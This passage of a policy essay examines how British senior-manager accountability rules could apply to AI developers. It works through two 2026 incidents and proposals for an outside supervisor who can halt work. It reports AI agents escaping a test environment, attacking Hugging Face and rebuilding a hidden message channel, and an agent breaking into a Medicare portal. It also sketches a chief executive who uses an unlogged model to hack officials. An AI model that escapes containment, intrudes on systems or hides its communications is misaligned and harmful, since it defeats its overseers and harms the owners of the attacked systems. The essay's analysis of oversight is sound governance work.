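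A company could misuse the map by giving a title to someone with no real power and blaming that person when something goes wrong. The British rules offer some protection. A senior manager is liable only for failing to take reasonable steps, and someone who asked for staff and was refused has a good defence. The chief executive remains answerable for choosing the person and for the refusal. Similarly, *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that in *ASIC v Bekier* Australia's Federal Court found that two senior executives of Star Entertainment, a casino company, had breached their duty of care, partly by not informing the board of risks. The court dismissed the claims against the non-executive directors. An executive who passes a warning upwards in writing therefore protects himself and makes it harder for his superiors to claim they did not know.

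### Two incidents of 2026

OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision, when they left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Forlini reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly a day later. Engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on a brief by a UN scientific panel.

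In the other incident, in June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, it emailed the public tips inbox of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The agency read the email the following afternoon, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

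If OpenAI had been subject to a regime like the SMCR, a regulator could have asked the people on the map these questions. Most of the questions have no public answer, so the table is not a finding against anyone.

| Holder | Hugging Face breach | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Head of research | How did you check that the test environment was contained? Who decided to continue after May? | What limits did you set on an agent that could not get the data it wanted? |
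| Head of security | Who investigated the traffic in May, and why did no alarm stop the attack in July? | Why did it take almost two months to notice the breach? |
| Head of safety | How were engineers supposed to pass on a warning? | Who chose to wait after 12 August, and why did you use a public inbox? |
| Chief risk officer | Did you review the test before it began? | Did you challenge the delay? |
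| Chief executive | How did you satisfy yourself that dangerous tests were contained? | When did you learn of the breach, and what did you do? |

Once OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face incident, the disclosure duty would have raised little difficulty, because the company announced this within a day. A case would depend on the traffic in May. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response, but the British test considers what a manager knew or should have known at the time. If the engineers told nobody senior, the head of research could argue, as Pottage did, that he had seen no reason to investigate further. The regulator would then ask why he had no system for bringing such warnings to him.

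Restarting the tests might be harder to defend. OpenAI had rebuilt a service that the agents were using to exchange unauthorised messages, and according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the agents created a replacement within days of the tests resuming. If staff knew that the rebuild had removed a message channel, the manager who approved the restart should have checked that the agents could not recreate it. The manager would have a much better defence if the rebuild was routine maintenance.

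The Medicare case depends mainly on disclosure and would be simpler to prove. OpenAI knew of the breach by 12 August and reported it on 10 September. A regulator would still have to establish which senior manager knew, because a record made by the security team doesn't show that anyone more senior had read it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its voluntary disclosures. A disclosure duty would have removed the need to devise one. After changing its policy,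 OpenAI told New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. Better monitoring helped it detect that breach sooner, but doesn't explain why it waited 29 days to disclose the earlier one after finding it.

Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. A regulator that punished late reports severely could therefore encourage companies not to report at all. It would need to penalise concealment much more heavily than delay, and give credit to companies that come forward. The British rule requires senior managers to inform the regulator, but only Services Australia could take the portal offline, so the duty would also have to include informing victims. Australia is considering compulsory reporting, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome.

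The aftermath also exposed a problem of jurisdiction. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the Sydney hearing and sent Kwon instead (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). A separate Senate inquiry asked Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in writing to appear (Reuters, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI*, 2026). Such requests are much weaker than a bank regulator's power over someone it has approved.

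Britain applies the SMCR to foreign banks through their London branches, because banks must accept the rules to do business there. A developer's local office may only sell its products, while executives in California decide how to test them. Holding the local manager responsible for their decisions would be scapegoating. To grant access to its market, a foreign government would have to insist that the executive who makes the decisions accept responsibility. If a small country did this, the developer might prefer to leave. The United States, where the leading companies have their headquarters, could enforce such a duty much more easily.

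### When the chief executive is the wrongdoer

Suppose a chief executive wants power for himself. He tells a few trusted engineers to set up a copy of the company's best model that follows only his orders and keeps no records. He then uses it to break into officials' computers and gain political influence.

The SMCR would give a regulator grounds to act against the chief executive. He would have broken the rule on integrity, which applies to chief executives as well as traders, so the regulator would not need to argue about whether he took reasonable steps. It would be harder to discover what he was doing and stop him.

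In a bank, senior managers have some reason to want a rogue trader caught, because his losses may bring them down too. If the wrongdoer is the chief executive of an AI developer, the managers on its responsibilities map work for him. He can appoint them, influence their pay and control what they see. Rogue traders also needed help from people they had deceived. Leeson needed Barings' London office to send money, and any of the people involved could have refused. A chief executive with capable AI agents may need the cooperation of far fewer people. The threat of a penalty is also weaker, because the regulator may no longer have authority over him if his plan succeeds.

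The Staley cases suggest that a regulator can punish a chief executive, but slowly and for specific acts. Staley kept his job after using Barclays' security staff to look for a whistleblower, and the tribunal did not uphold his ban until six years after the misleading letter, relying on his emails as proof. A chief executive who controls the records could make such proof much harder to find, and could use AI to search staff messages for the source of a complaint.

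Control officers whom the chief executive cannot dismiss would help. The board could reserve the power to remove the chief risk officer and the head of security or cut their pay, and could tell the regulator whenever it used that power. Existing arrangements are weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives OpenAI its highest rating for internal challenge because the company has a Safety Advisory Group, but notes that its leaders can decide without the group. The paper finds no standing challenge function at Anthropic. If the chief executive also controls the board, as a founder with most of the votes may, even protected officers are safe only if the regulator must consent to their dismissal.

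The disclosure duty would be more useful here than the duty to supervise. Each senior manager would be personally obliged to tell the regulator what the chief executive was doing, and an order from above would be no excuse, as the MUFG case showed in Britain. If six of them know and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of staying silent, the chance that all six stay silent is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. The real chance is probably higher, because the same person chose them all and they may influence one another. Ordinary engineers would therefore also need confidential access to the regulator.

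None of this helps if nobody notices the misuse. The company could send an outside body records of how staff use its most powerful models, so that the chief executive could not delete them. It could also require two senior people to approve any copy of a model that runs without the usual safeguards. The chief executive might persuade or deceive the second person, but could no longer act alone.

### An outside supervisor who can halt work

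Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an outsider with the power to stop a developer's work. Their October 2026 paper has three main measures:

- a named person for every consequential decision, with a record of who challenged it
- an independent supervisor inside each developer who can halt certain activities
- two published figures for each new generation of systems, one for how long it took to build and the other for how long an independent team took to check it

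A developer could start by publishing its arrangements without waiting for competitors. A contract would then give the supervisor its powers, and legislation would eventually make the system mandatory.

The decision record would show who approved a release over a colleague's written warning, while an SMCR map assigns responsibility for whole areas of a business. But in May 2026 nobody at OpenAI seems to have recognised that a decision was needed, and a decision record has no entry for a warning that nobody considered, so a developer would need both documents.

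Such records could become defensive paperwork, as some bankers say has happened under the SMCR. To address this, the paper proposes requiring the record before the decision and judging executives on whether they answered the warning, not on whether the result was good. It also recommends counting how many decisions changed after a challenge, which is more informative than counting completed forms, although a company could inflate the number by changing trivial decisions. The paper acknowledges that too much personal exposure would still lead people to choose whatever is easiest to defend.

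The supervisor is the most useful addition for dealing with a rogue chief executive. Developers would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its own supervisor directly. The person with the power to halt work would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. They could halt large training runs, the release of highly capable models, and agents operating outside a contained environment. Because this power can be used before any harm occurs, it also offers some protection against irreversible harm.

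That list doesn't cover a chief executive who misuses an existing model inside the company without starting a training run, releasing anything or letting an agent out. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for regulating the whole company applies here, and the supervisor would also need authority over powerful internal uses.

The evidence for the proposal is mostly analogy. The paper lists fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervisors, but says they illustrate principles and don't show that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of its four authors declare that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they might benefit if developers adopted the idea.

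They also acknowledge that a contract would be least binding in the most important cases. A company ordered to halt work worth billions could withdraw or move the work to another country, so they think the system would eventually need a law. A supervisor with legal powers must also be willing to use them. The Swiss regulator FINMA worried about Credit Suisse for years and took many measures, but it had not used its strongest power by the time the bank collapsed in 2023.
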